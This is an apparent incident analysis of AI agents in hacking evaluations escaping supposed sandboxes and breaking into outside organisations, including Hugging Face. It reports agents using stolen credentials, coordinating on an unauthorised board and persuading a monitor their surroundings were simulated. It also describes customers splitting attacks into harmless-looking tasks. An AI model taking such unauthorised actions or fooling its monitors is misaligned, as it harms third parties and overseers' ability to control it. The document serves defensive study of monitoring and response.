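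Nearly all of this history comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators did not examine how the company had handled the incident, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed what its staff knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its accompanying post uses "should", which is fairer given the decision of 27 June.

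### Anthropic's search of its archive

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, looking for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the internet. It selected 141,006 runs where this could have happened. That day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had been online, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. Four of those runs were against the same company.

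A search that took about a day found break-ins dating back to April. If the organisation had regularly run an automated check for contact with public internet addresses in tests that should have had none, it would probably have found the earliest break-ins months sooner.

Anthropic found the fourth incident later than the others because it had used an AI agent to speed up the search for relevant records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. When they scanned it, they found the January run, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's machine. The July scan of 141,006 runs had not included this one, and its results gave no assurance about runs outside the selection. Starting from a list taken from the systems that launch the tests would be safer than relying on a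 search.

The January run also included a simpler warning sign, repeated failed attempts to quit. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended. An alert for such attempts would not require judging whether the model was misbehaving, and here it could have brought in a person before the break-in.

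After finding this incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones. Finding all four again is useful but weak evidence that the method works, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

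### How many flags are real

As in the Quay example, break-ins are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor had covered the 141,006 runs, caught all six bad ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 141,000. It would have raised 141 false alarms and 6 real ones, so about 4% of its alarms would have been real.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False flags | All flags | Share that are real |
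|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 1,416 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 147 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 20 | 30% |

A 4% rate is manageable for a company, and finding intrusions into other companies justifies the review time. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each flag, 147 flags take about 74 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. If the runs were spread over six months, there would be less than one flag a day.

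Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when 24 out of 25 flags are false. Anthropic found a related problem in its training programme, where automated monitors flagged flawed training environments but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. OpenAI's decision of 27 June was also an error of human judgement after automated detection had worked, but the staff there had understood what they were looking at.

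Anyone comparing monitors should also check whether an error rate is per run or per action. The calculation above assumes that 0.1% of harmless runs are wrongly flagged. If the monitor instead wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, independently of one another, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). About 89,000 harmless runs would then need review, and the monitor would be useless unless something else filtered its output.

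### What reasoning monitors missed

A monitor is unlikely to catch every bad run. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several of its monitoring systems. One was the classifier that checks actions before they run in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent. Another was an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. It looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also designed it to catch unusually reckless actions like those in the incidents.

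| System | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the run, but only through the model's own remarks about harm |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose to about 50%.

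The internal research model's run, however, suggests that monitors shouldn't ignore reasoning altogether. The monitor found nothing wrong in the actions or their results, and it caught the incident only because the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning. A cautious operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises a flag. This would cost up to twice as much and produce more false alarms. Three incidents are too few to show whether it would be worth it, but they show that either version alone can fail.

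Anthropic reports better results for two other systems. Its classifiers for blocking cyberattacks by customers would have stopped all three runs, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of words) of the prompt and instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. They would also have stopped harmless exercises, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. New monitors that block actions in real time also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, partly to catch this behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle new behaviour.

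### Would OpenAI's monitor have paged staff in time?

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitor had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. The timestamps in OpenAI's technical report allow a partial test of this claim. The breach could reasonably be dated to either of two times on 11 July: 04:38 UTC, when a Hugging Face machine first disclosed internal data, or 16:07 UTC, when an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine.

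| Activity a monitor could have flagged | Time (UTC) | Before the first leaked data | Before the first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 hours | 88 hours |
| First message on the new board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 hours | 72 hours |
| First command on the Modal customer's machine | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 hours | 56 hours |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours | 30 hours |

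The monitor would have met the deadline on either date even if it had missed the first two events. If it had reacted only to the shared credentials, it would have met the deadline set by the first command but not the one set by the first leaked data.

However, "more than a day" of warning for Hugging Face would not necessarily have protected anyone else. The agents entered the Modal customer's machine almost two days before the first leak, so that customer would have needed an alert on 8 July. The definition of unauthorised access used here also includes any use of someone else's Hugging Face account, and by that definition the agents' breaches began in May.

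It is less certain that the monitor would have performed so well without hindsight. OpenAI says that, for its retrospective analysis, it improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It has not said how much of that improvement is in the version it tested for this claim, or how many false alarms the monitor produces. The number of false alarms matters a great deal in hacking tests, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

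A page would also have had to lead to a decision. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached responders who understood much of it, but the run continued. OpenAI's claim is plausible about when responders would have been paged. Whether the page would have prevented the breach at Hugging Face depends on what they were obliged to do in response.

### New rules for pausing and escalating

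OpenAI has since changed those obligations and now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The requirement covers all tool use by its more powerful Astra-class models. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

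Once paged, staff have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says the flagged process halts immediately at that point, which makes the rule sound more automatic than it is. OpenAI is still working on a system that ends a test when nobody answers the page.

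The rule's main strength is that it makes someone justify letting a test continue, instead of requiring someone to argue for stopping it. But its effect depends on what "false" means. On 27 June the responders could have said within half an hour that the port sweep came from an authorised hacking test and not from an outside attacker. The new rule would have changed nothing that day if that counts as clearing the alert.

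OpenAI's planned severity triggers would close this gap. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that must be escalated whatever the explanation, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing a third party's security controls. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination on 27 June, and arguably in late May.

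OpenAI also intends to decide who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected organisations and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart might have mattered most on 7 July. Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI published it in August, so an outside reviewer should ask for the finished list of triggers and for records of actual pauses.

Pausing training is expensive, and an organisation may abandon a rule that requires it when a deadline is near. OpenAI has shown some willingness to pause. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models the company meant to release. Those pauses followed a public crisis, though, and a better test will be whether OpenAI pauses an important training run over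 an ambiguous alert when there is no crisis.

Anthropic's changes of 31 August put more emphasis on blocking. A new classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets online. When it detects this behaviour, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

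OpenAI's two half-hour windows allow up to an hour between a flag and a pause. That would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face intrusion, where more than eleven hours passed between the first leaked data and the first command. It would have been too slow for the package that Mythos 5 published, which fifteen outside systems ran within about an hour. An action that takes effect as soon as it reaches the public has to be blocked in advance.

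Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt several practices:

- cut off internet access by default and check this before every evaluation
- confirm that the task can be solved
- state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment
- run a live monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves it

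Giving the monitor the scope is probably the most useful of these for detection. The monitor can then check whether an agent is contacting anything outside the list of permitted targets, regardless of the agent's reasoning about simulations. Otherwise it must judge whether the agent is misbehaving, and Mythos 5's reasoning shows how an agent can persuade a monitor that it is not. A monitor with the scope would still miss an agent that reaches outsiders through a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

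### Detecting misuse by customers

A provider monitoring its customers does not write the tasks they give the AI, and may not know what they have permission to do. A security consultant testing a client's systems can send almost the same requests as a criminal attacking them.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. By its account, the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

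The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. A filter that judges one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting such an attack. The provider has to connect requests across a session, and sometimes across accounts, much as Hugging Face's software connected weak signals from different machines. The provider may see the same customer approaching several targets, which gives it an advantage over the victims, who each see only their own part of the attack.

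Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the provider's record was again an imperfect guide to what had happened. A provider that identified victims from such a transcript could alarm organisations that had not been breached. It needs logs from the organisations named in the transcript to confirm which intrusions succeeded.

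Newer classifiers may make a campaign like this harder to run. Anthropic tested its current cyber classifiers on transcripts of the three test incidents, using only the models' actions and leaving out the prompts that announced a hacking exercise. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a customer's session. The 2025 attackers tried to disguise their work, but the models in the test incidents did not, so the result probably overstates how often the classifiers would catch a careful customer.

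## How long detection took and where the time went

OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and OpenAI's own alert came 8 days, 7 hours and 25 minutes later, at 12:03 on 19 July. This gap is easy to misread because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion almost six days before the alert, and the alert was about something else. The Claude incidents went unrecognised for months, mainly because nobody was looking.

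### Dates and intervals

"Unknown" in this table means that the companies' accounts from July and August give no date.

| | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Three Claude incidents disclosed in July | Claude Opus 4.6 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | April for the earliest; unknown for the rest | January |
| Affected organisation recognises it | By 13 July, 14:14 UTC; exact time unknown | Two had not noticed before Anthropic told them; third unknown | Unknown |
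| Operator recognises it | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 24 July | August at the earliest |
| Someone knows which AI and operator did it | 20 July | 24 July | August at the earliest |
| Operator tells the affected organisation | 20 July | 27 July for two; third not reached by 30 July | Unknown |
| First public statement | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 30 July | September |
| **Detection delay** | At most 2 days 10 hours | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | At least 6 months |
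| **Attribution delay** | About 7 days | None | None |
| **Notification delay** | Less than a day | 3 days for two; third unknown | Unknown |
| **Disclosure delay** | About 3 days (Hugging Face); 1 day (OpenAI) | 6 days | Unknown |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion at most 58 hours after the first leak. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so someone had recognised the incident by then. In its first statement, on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If "this week" began on Monday, detection took at least 43 hours.

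The delay on OpenAI's side should be measured to 20 July, when it connected its own alert with Hugging Face. That makes the delay about nine days. OpenAI has not published the hour, so the exact figure is between 8 days 19 hours and 9 days 19 hours.

Other people whose accounts the agents used may have waited longer. OpenAI has not said when it discovered the use of a Hugging Face user's token on 13 May, but if it did so on 20 July or later, detection took at least 68 days. OpenAI's technical report gives no dates for OpenAI's notices to the Modal customer or the owners of the other accounts.

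Anthropic's July post gives only the month of the earliest entries in the Claude incidents, so the range is 85 to 114 days. Anthropic wrote in the post that it notified all three organisations on 27 July, but also that it was still trying to reach one of them. The table leaves that notification delay open because a message nobody has received does not end it.

### Where the press gives other dates

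Several press accounts rely on a Reuters report that appeared before OpenAI published its timeline. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites that report as saying that OpenAI's staff found evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that the two companies apparently did not communicate until 20 July. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach Exposes a Blind Spot in Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, says OpenAI determined on 16 July that its agent was responsible.

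The 16 July date for OpenAI's discovery is probably a misreading. According to Engadget, OpenAI began to suspect its own agent only after Hugging Face published its statement, which appeared on 16 July. That later suspicion seems to have been misread as a finding made on the same day. If the date were right, it would be damaging, because OpenAI would have known for four days before telling Hugging Face and would have kept running the test for three of them.

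OpenAI's date of 20 July is better supported. According to its technical report, responders made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, asked the company to replace them, and learned that it had already replaced two. Willison reported much the same story from OpenAI's conference talk. Both versions come from OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the later date, but Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could contradict a false account.

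The technical report also corrects the claim that the companies first spoke on 20 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nothing published shows that OpenAI suspected its own agents at that point.

### Which of the days mattered

About 70% of the interval between the first leak and OpenAI's alert fell after the last known action at Hugging Face. A faster OpenAI could have spared Hugging Face a week of uncertainty, but only a response during the first 58 hours could have limited what the agents took. OpenAI's timeline shows what they had obtained by when:

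| Time (UTC) | Hours since the first leak | What the agents had done |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 05:04 | 0.4 | Shared live Hugging Face credentials with one another |
| 11 July, 16:07 | 11 | Run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 20:18 | 16 | Taken a key to the company's private network |
| 12 July, 16:18 | 36 | Collected database credentials and dozens of keys to outside services |
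| 13 July, 00:50 | 44 | Downloaded private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | 58 | Last recovered action |

If a responder had cut off access by 22:00 on Saturday 11 July, the agents would already have had some valuable credentials, but probably not the source code or Sunday's much larger haul. The same response on Sunday evening would have protected the source code but little else.

Both detection and the early end of many of the agents' runs limited the damage. METR found that these runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. Hugging Face's own count of recovered actions also fell, from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. If those runs had continued, the same detection delay might have led to more damage at the company.

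Containment failed in this case, since the agents reached the internet, and most of the week that OpenAI lost came after the harm. IANS quotes one of its advisers, George Gerchow, calling the case "a dwell time failure" and not a containment failure, which seems wrong on both counts. (Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected.) But IANS draws a useful exercise from the case, which is to work out how long an organisation's most privileged agent could act outside its instructions before a person noticed. An organisation that can't give that time in hours would have done no better than OpenAI.

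The later days of delay did cause some harm. The agents had been using the outside account where OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials for storage since 9 July, and some of its contents were public. Until OpenAI connected the two investigations, it could not tell Hugging Face which credentials were there. The ExploitGym runs also continued, and on 19 July agents took over much of OpenAI's research environment.

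### What caused the delays

Six causes account for most of the lost time. For each cause, the table lists a step that would probably have prevented harm and one that would only have let people learn of the incident sooner.

| Cause | Delay it lengthened | Would probably have prevented harm | Would only have shortened the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low alert severity (Hugging Face) | Detection | Paging someone on Saturday evening | Reading the alerts earlier on Monday |
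| Weekend cover (Hugging Face, perhaps others) | Detection, perhaps notification | Staff on duty with authority to cut access | Sending Anthropic's notices on a Saturday |
| A plausible innocent explanation (OpenAI) | Detection | Pausing the test on 27 June | Reopening the June alert after Hugging Face's statement |
| Behaviour that fell between safety and security teams (OpenAI) | Detection | One person responsible for such reports in May | Bringing the teams together on 19 July |
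| A false belief that the test was sealed (Anthropic and Irregular) | Detection | Checking for internet access before each run | Reading the transcripts afterwards |
| No reason to suspect one's own system (OpenAI) | Attribution | Nothing, for Hugging Face | Searching OpenAI's logs on 16 July |

Better thresholds can only partly solve the problem of low severity. *SEC536*, from the security training organisation SANS, observes that the agents' early probes were each too minor for anyone to escalate. It recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program has reason to use. A single use of a decoy is strong evidence, so nobody has to combine weak signals.

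Decoy credentials might have led to earlier detection. The first leak exposed a machine's stored secrets, and within half an hour the agents were sharing credentials from it. If one of those had been a decoy and an agent had tried it that morning, Hugging Face could have had a clear alarm hours before the first command at 16:07. This assumes that the alarm would have reached someone on a Saturday and that the agents wouldn't have recognised the decoy, though SANS thinks agents are poor at telling decoys from real credentials.

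### Weekends

Weekend cover probably mattered most at Hugging Face, where the agents did most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday. The company later changed its paging, which suggests it agreed.

OpenAI's alerts also came on weekends. The port sweep alert came on Saturday 27 June, the discovery of the compromised package store on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, and the 19 July alert at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't blame weekends for any of this, its staff responded each time, and three alerts are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a weekend responder may find it harder to reach someone who can recognise strange agent behaviour or authorise an expensive shutdown, so a company should check that its on-call staff can do both.

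Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday. It may have needed the weekend to confirm what had happened and find the right contacts. The delay was short compared with the months before it, and Anthropic had already stopped the tests. But the models had taken working credentials from some of these organisations, and each extra day gave anyone else who had found those credentials more time to use them.

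### Warnings that the delay figures leave out

The most harmful problem at OpenAI was that warning signs had a plausible innocent explanation, but the table of dates barely shows this. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access about 46 days before the first leak at Hugging Face, on-call staff diagnosed the port sweep 14 days before the leak, and responders found the compromised package store less than six days before it. All three events happened before the point from which Hugging Face's detection time is measured.

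The measure therefore does not penalise OpenAI for ignoring a warning. It would not have credited OpenAI for acting on one either, because a pause on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion and left no delay to measure. Anyone judging an operator should ask for the dates of both the first warning and the first harm.

The evidence that the behaviour was not clearly any one team's responsibility is weaker. OpenAI's technical report says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. This is plausible, since a port sweep looks like a matter for security staff, while agents leaving notes for one another could look like an oddity of training. However, the problem in May could have been an ordinary failure to pass on a report, and a new protocol for joint response would not fix that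 unless someone has a duty to use it.

OpenAI's size may have contributed to the delay. Engadget reports that Reuters' sources said the company runs many tests at once, which makes them hard for staff to monitor. This is a good reason to automate the monitoring, but it does little to excuse what happened on 27 June, when the monitoring had worked.

### Why a late search can still prevent harm

The longest delays came from the mistaken belief that the test environments had no internet access. Anthropic's July post lists measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly.

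The first of these could have prevented the break-ins altogether. A review of finished runs could not have helped the first victim, but it might have protected later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine in January, about three months before the earliest entries that Anthropic disclosed in July. If Anthropic had read that transcript in February, it would have had a strong reason to check its other test environments for internet access, and might have found the fault before it affected three more organisations. The last column of the table of causes therefore applies only to a single incident. An operator that runs the same kind of test every week should treat a late discovery as a warning that the next run may have the same fault.

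### Four days without suspecting its own agents

Hugging Face's statement of 16 July described an attacker that seemed to use a framework built for security research and worked from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running security tests in short-lived sandboxes at the time, and ten days before the statement it had rebuilt a package store that its agents had taken over. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was a victim.

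That was a reasonable thing to ask, but any developer testing hacking agents should also have searched its own records for contact with Hugging Face. The agents had tried to fetch files from the site through OpenAI's package store on 8 July, so a search could have given the answer three or four days sooner. It would also have given OpenAI a chance to stop the tests before 19 July, which makes such a search worthwhile even when the outside victim has already contained the damage.

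When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package store had appeared in its investigation. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first saw that name or whether its staff understood what it was. If they did, they could have shortened the attribution delay by calling OpenAI.

Hugging Face also lost time because it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), whose safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would normally take days. It hasn't said how much time it lost to the refusals. The record was also hard to read because, according to SANS, it was full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that resembled malicious software.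 Having a tested model ready in advance would have shortened the analysis, though it would not have stopped the intrusion.

### Comparison with ordinary intrusions

The usual benchmark for detection time is *M-Trends*, the annual report of the Google-owned security company Mandiant. It measures dwell time, the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its detection. The 2025 edition covers intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024, so its figures are only a rough guide to 2026. The global median was 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion itself and 26 when an outside party reported it. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from somebody else, including attackers who announced themselves with a ransom note.

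Hugging Face took at most two and a half days to detect the intrusion, against a median of ten days for victims who find an intruder themselves. It still lost source code and credentials, because the agents went from their first command to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. A company could halve its dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, and still be worse off if intruders have become ten times faster. The better target is to respond before an intruder can move from one machine to the rest of the network, which in this case meant responding within hours.

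Mandiant's figures do not measure how long an attacker takes to realise that it is attacking someone, so they include no equivalent to OpenAI's nine days. The closest comparison treats OpenAI as the victim. Its agents gained administrator access to the package store at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, and responders opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July, almost exactly nine days later. That is close to the median for ordinary intrusions, although OpenAI has far more security staff than most companies. It also took an outage to draw attention to the problem.

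The earliest Claude intrusions took three to four times as long to discover as Mandiant's median for intrusions that outsiders report. An ordinary intruder may use that time to steal more, whereas the Claude runs that broke in were active for no more than 34 hours. The danger afterwards came from what they left behind, such as exposed credentials and, in one case, a remote-control script. Eighty-five days of undetected exposure is therefore bad, but probably less harmful than having a criminal active in the network for that long.

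### Why these cases cannot yield a rate

There are too few AI cases to calculate a typical delay or the share of victims who notice. Among the three organisations for which it is clear whether they noticed, Hugging Face did and two of Anthropic's victims did not. Outsiders therefore discovered two of the three, which is close to Mandiant's 57%, but even if these were three cases drawn at random, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 9% to 99%.

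The figures include only incidents that somebody has found, so they are not a random sample, and the longest delays are missing. Suppose AI agents enter ten organisations on 1 January. Three notice, after two, three and five days, and by July nobody has found the other seven incidents. The median of the known delays is three days, while the true median is more than six months. Mandiant's figures have a version of this problem, since a company that never discovers an intrusion does not hire anyone to investigate it.

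The known cases also depend on one another, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start its own search two days later. If OpenAI had disclosed a month later, the delay for the earliest Claude entries would probably have been a month longer, even though Anthropic's ability to detect them would have been the same. Four developers have now announced incidents of this kind, and nobody knows how many others have searched and found nothing, or have not searched.

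A rate of break-ins per test is also hard to state. Anthropic's July search found about one bad run in 23,500, and its wider search found about one in 69 million. The rates differ nearly 3,000-fold because the first search covered only cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access, while the second also covered a vast amount of other work. Four of the six runs found in July came from the same exercise, which used a badly chosen company name, so they are closer to one accident than to four separate ones.

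Calculating a useful rate would require developers to publish how many runs they searched, how they selected them and when they looked, even when they found nothing. It would also require an agreed event to count from. In the OpenAI case, the time to 20 July was 68 days from the first use of a Hugging Face user's token, 11 days from the first command in the Modal customer's container and 9 days from the first leak at Hugging Face.

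## Establishing that two organisations are seeing the same incident

On 19 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating an intrusion, and neither knew that the intrusions were connected. They found out the next day, largely by accident. Organisations can miss a real connection, as these two did for several days. They can also assume a connection that isn't there, and the affected organisation may then stop looking for an intruder who is still active.

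### The contacts of 17 to 20 July

Hugging Face's statement of 16 July gave outsiders little to check against their own records. Hugging Face wrote that it had extracted indicators, which are traces such as addresses, account names and file hashes that let investigators recognise the same activity elsewhere. It published none of these indicators, but it gave an email address for security concerns.

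OpenAI made contact on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data, but Willison lists the enquiry under 16 July. Time zones might explain the difference, since an evening in California is already the next day in UTC. Companies comparing evidence should give all times in UTC.

On 19 July, OpenAI began a separate investigation after an alert about its own systems. Its responders analysed a file that agents had stored on the platform the company calls Organization 1, and traced the file to one user's account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found there, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also said its investigators had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

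OpenAI's stated confidence rose with the evidence. According to its technical report, the two credentials made a shared incident "possible", and OpenAI judged the connection "likely" later that day. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that "we now know" its models were responsible.

Hugging Face may have had reason to ask AI developers sooner. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying the company had suspected a "frontier lab" because the agent was so sophisticated. There are few frontier labs, so Hugging Face could have sent each one a short list of indicators to search for. But Delangue wrote about the suspicion after learning that the agent was OpenAI's, and it may have been weaker at the time.

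### How much each match was worth

The two credentials were weaker evidence than they seem. By 16 July Hugging Face had begun replacing secrets as a precaution, beyond those it knew the intruder had taken. If it replaced a credential only as a precaution, the match is not evidence of who had held it. OpenAI's report treats the two as credentials that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking. That is probably right, but an investigator should always ask why the other side replaced a credential. Two matches would also be stronger evidence if OpenAI had sent only two credentials than if it had sent fifty, and it has not published the number.

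Other indicators have their own weaknesses:

| Shared indicator | Why it suggests one incident | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Both sides saw an intruder take or use it | Anyone could have found it if it was public |
| Outside storage account | Few people have a reason to use it | Other intruders may have the same leaked login |
| Private hostname | Outsiders rarely know it | Someone who had broken into the operator could know it |
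| Network address | Both sides can compare exact times | Agents relay traffic through other people's machines |
| Tools and files | Custom code is distinctive | Public benchmark code is available to everyone |
| Signs of agent behaviour | They narrow the search to organisations running AI | They don't identify which one |

Network addresses could easily have pointed to the wrong organisation in July. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face describes the Modal customer's container as the agents' base for outgoing traffic throughout the campaign. An investigator who looked up the source address of an attack would have found Modal or its customer, neither of which was behind the attack.

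The benchmark code that resembled malware was misleading too. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, responders rebuilt any system where they could not tell it from malware, and rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure in all. That was a sensible way to clean up, but finding the same benchmark code at two organisations is poor evidence that they are seeing the same incident, because many organisations run the same benchmarks.

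The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack, so an agent's notes may mention a login or server that never existed. Investigators should confirm such details in a server log before treating them as a match.

Several matching indicators can have a single cause, just as several alerts can. The Organization 1 account held Hugging Face credentials and attack files involving Artifactory, and some of its contents were public. A stranger who found the account could have taken the credentials, used them against Hugging Face and left traces of all three shared indicators. This is far-fetched, but the companies could rule it out only by comparing the agents' recorded actions with Hugging Face's logs.

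### When a coincidence looks like a match

Leaked credentials are the most likely source of a false match. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too.

In the invented case of Larch, the AI developer, and Quay, the freight company, Larch's transcripts might show its agent using a leaked Quay token once, while Quay's logs show ten logins with that token in the same week, each from a different address. One of those logins created the account that alarmed Quay's staff. If nothing else distinguishes the logins, the chance that Larch's agent created the account is only 10%.

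Suppose Larch's recorded login time is within ten seconds of the login that created the account. If another intruder was responsible and logged in at a random moment that week, the chance of such a close match is 20 seconds in 604,800, or about 1 in 30,000. The match therefore raises the odds that it was Larch from 1:9 to about 3,400:1.

But intruders do not always log in at random moments. If somebody posted the token on a forum and automated programs made all ten logins within a minute, about a third of the other logins would fall within ten seconds of Larch's, and the probability that Larch's agent created the account would be only about 25%. Quay should ask Larch for a detail that nobody else would know, such as the name the agent gave the new account. If Larch can read that name out of its transcript before Quay mentions it, Quay hardly needs the timing evidence.

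Two organisations can also identify the right operator but the wrong incident. OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, in work that OpenAI describes as unrelated to the July evaluation. Investigators who found that activity first might have matched it to the July intrusion because both involved OpenAI and stolen tokens. They would then have dated the intrusion two months too early, and might have stopped looking before they found the agents responsible. Each match should therefore identify a particular run or session as well as a company.

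### What to exchange, and in what order

The first things to exchange should be quick to search for and reveal little if the match turns out to be wrong. A reasonable order is:

1. Confirm who is calling by ringing back on a published number. An intruder could pose as a helpful AI developer to find out how much the victim knows.
2. Have each side write down its own indicators before it sees the other's list. People find matches more easily once they know what they are supposed to find.
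3. Exchange the time window, outgoing network addresses and private hostnames.
4. Exchange the outside accounts and services involved, and the names the agent gave to any accounts, files or repositories it created.
5. Compare fingerprints of credentials, as described below.
6. Compare passages of the transcript with server logs, after agreeing who may see them and what they may use them for.

Transcripts come last because they can contain other victims' data and may expose the operator to legal claims, while hostnames come early because they are easy to check. If OpenAI had included its Artifactory hostname in its enquiry of 17 July and Hugging Face had already found that name, the companies could have recognised that day that they were seeing the same incident. A developer that tests hacking agents could include such details in every such enquiry, even when it does not suspect its own agents.

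Revoking credentials should not wait for any of these steps. If an operator finds a working credential in an agent's files, it should immediately tell the organisation that issued it, whether or not there is a match. OpenAI did this on 20 July.

### Comparing credentials without exposing them

Two companies can check whether they hold the same credential by comparing hashes. A hash function turns text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but nobody can run the function backwards to recover the text. The operator sends the fingerprints, and the issuer hashes its own credentials with the same function and looks for matches. The two sides have to agree on the exact format first, because one stray space changes the whole fingerprint.

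This is safe for long random tokens but not for passwords that people choose. A token of 30 random letters and digits has about 6 × 10⁵³ possible values, far too many to try. But someone who intercepts the list could calculate the fingerprints of ten billion common passwords in ten seconds, at a billion a second.

A keyed hash solves part of this problem. The two companies agree on a secret key by phone and mix it into every hash, so an outsider who gets the list but not the key can't test guesses. The other company can still test guesses because it has the key. If that matters, the companies can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method in which each side learns only which entries the lists have in common. For a handful of passwords, it is easier to name the affected accounts and leave the passwords out.

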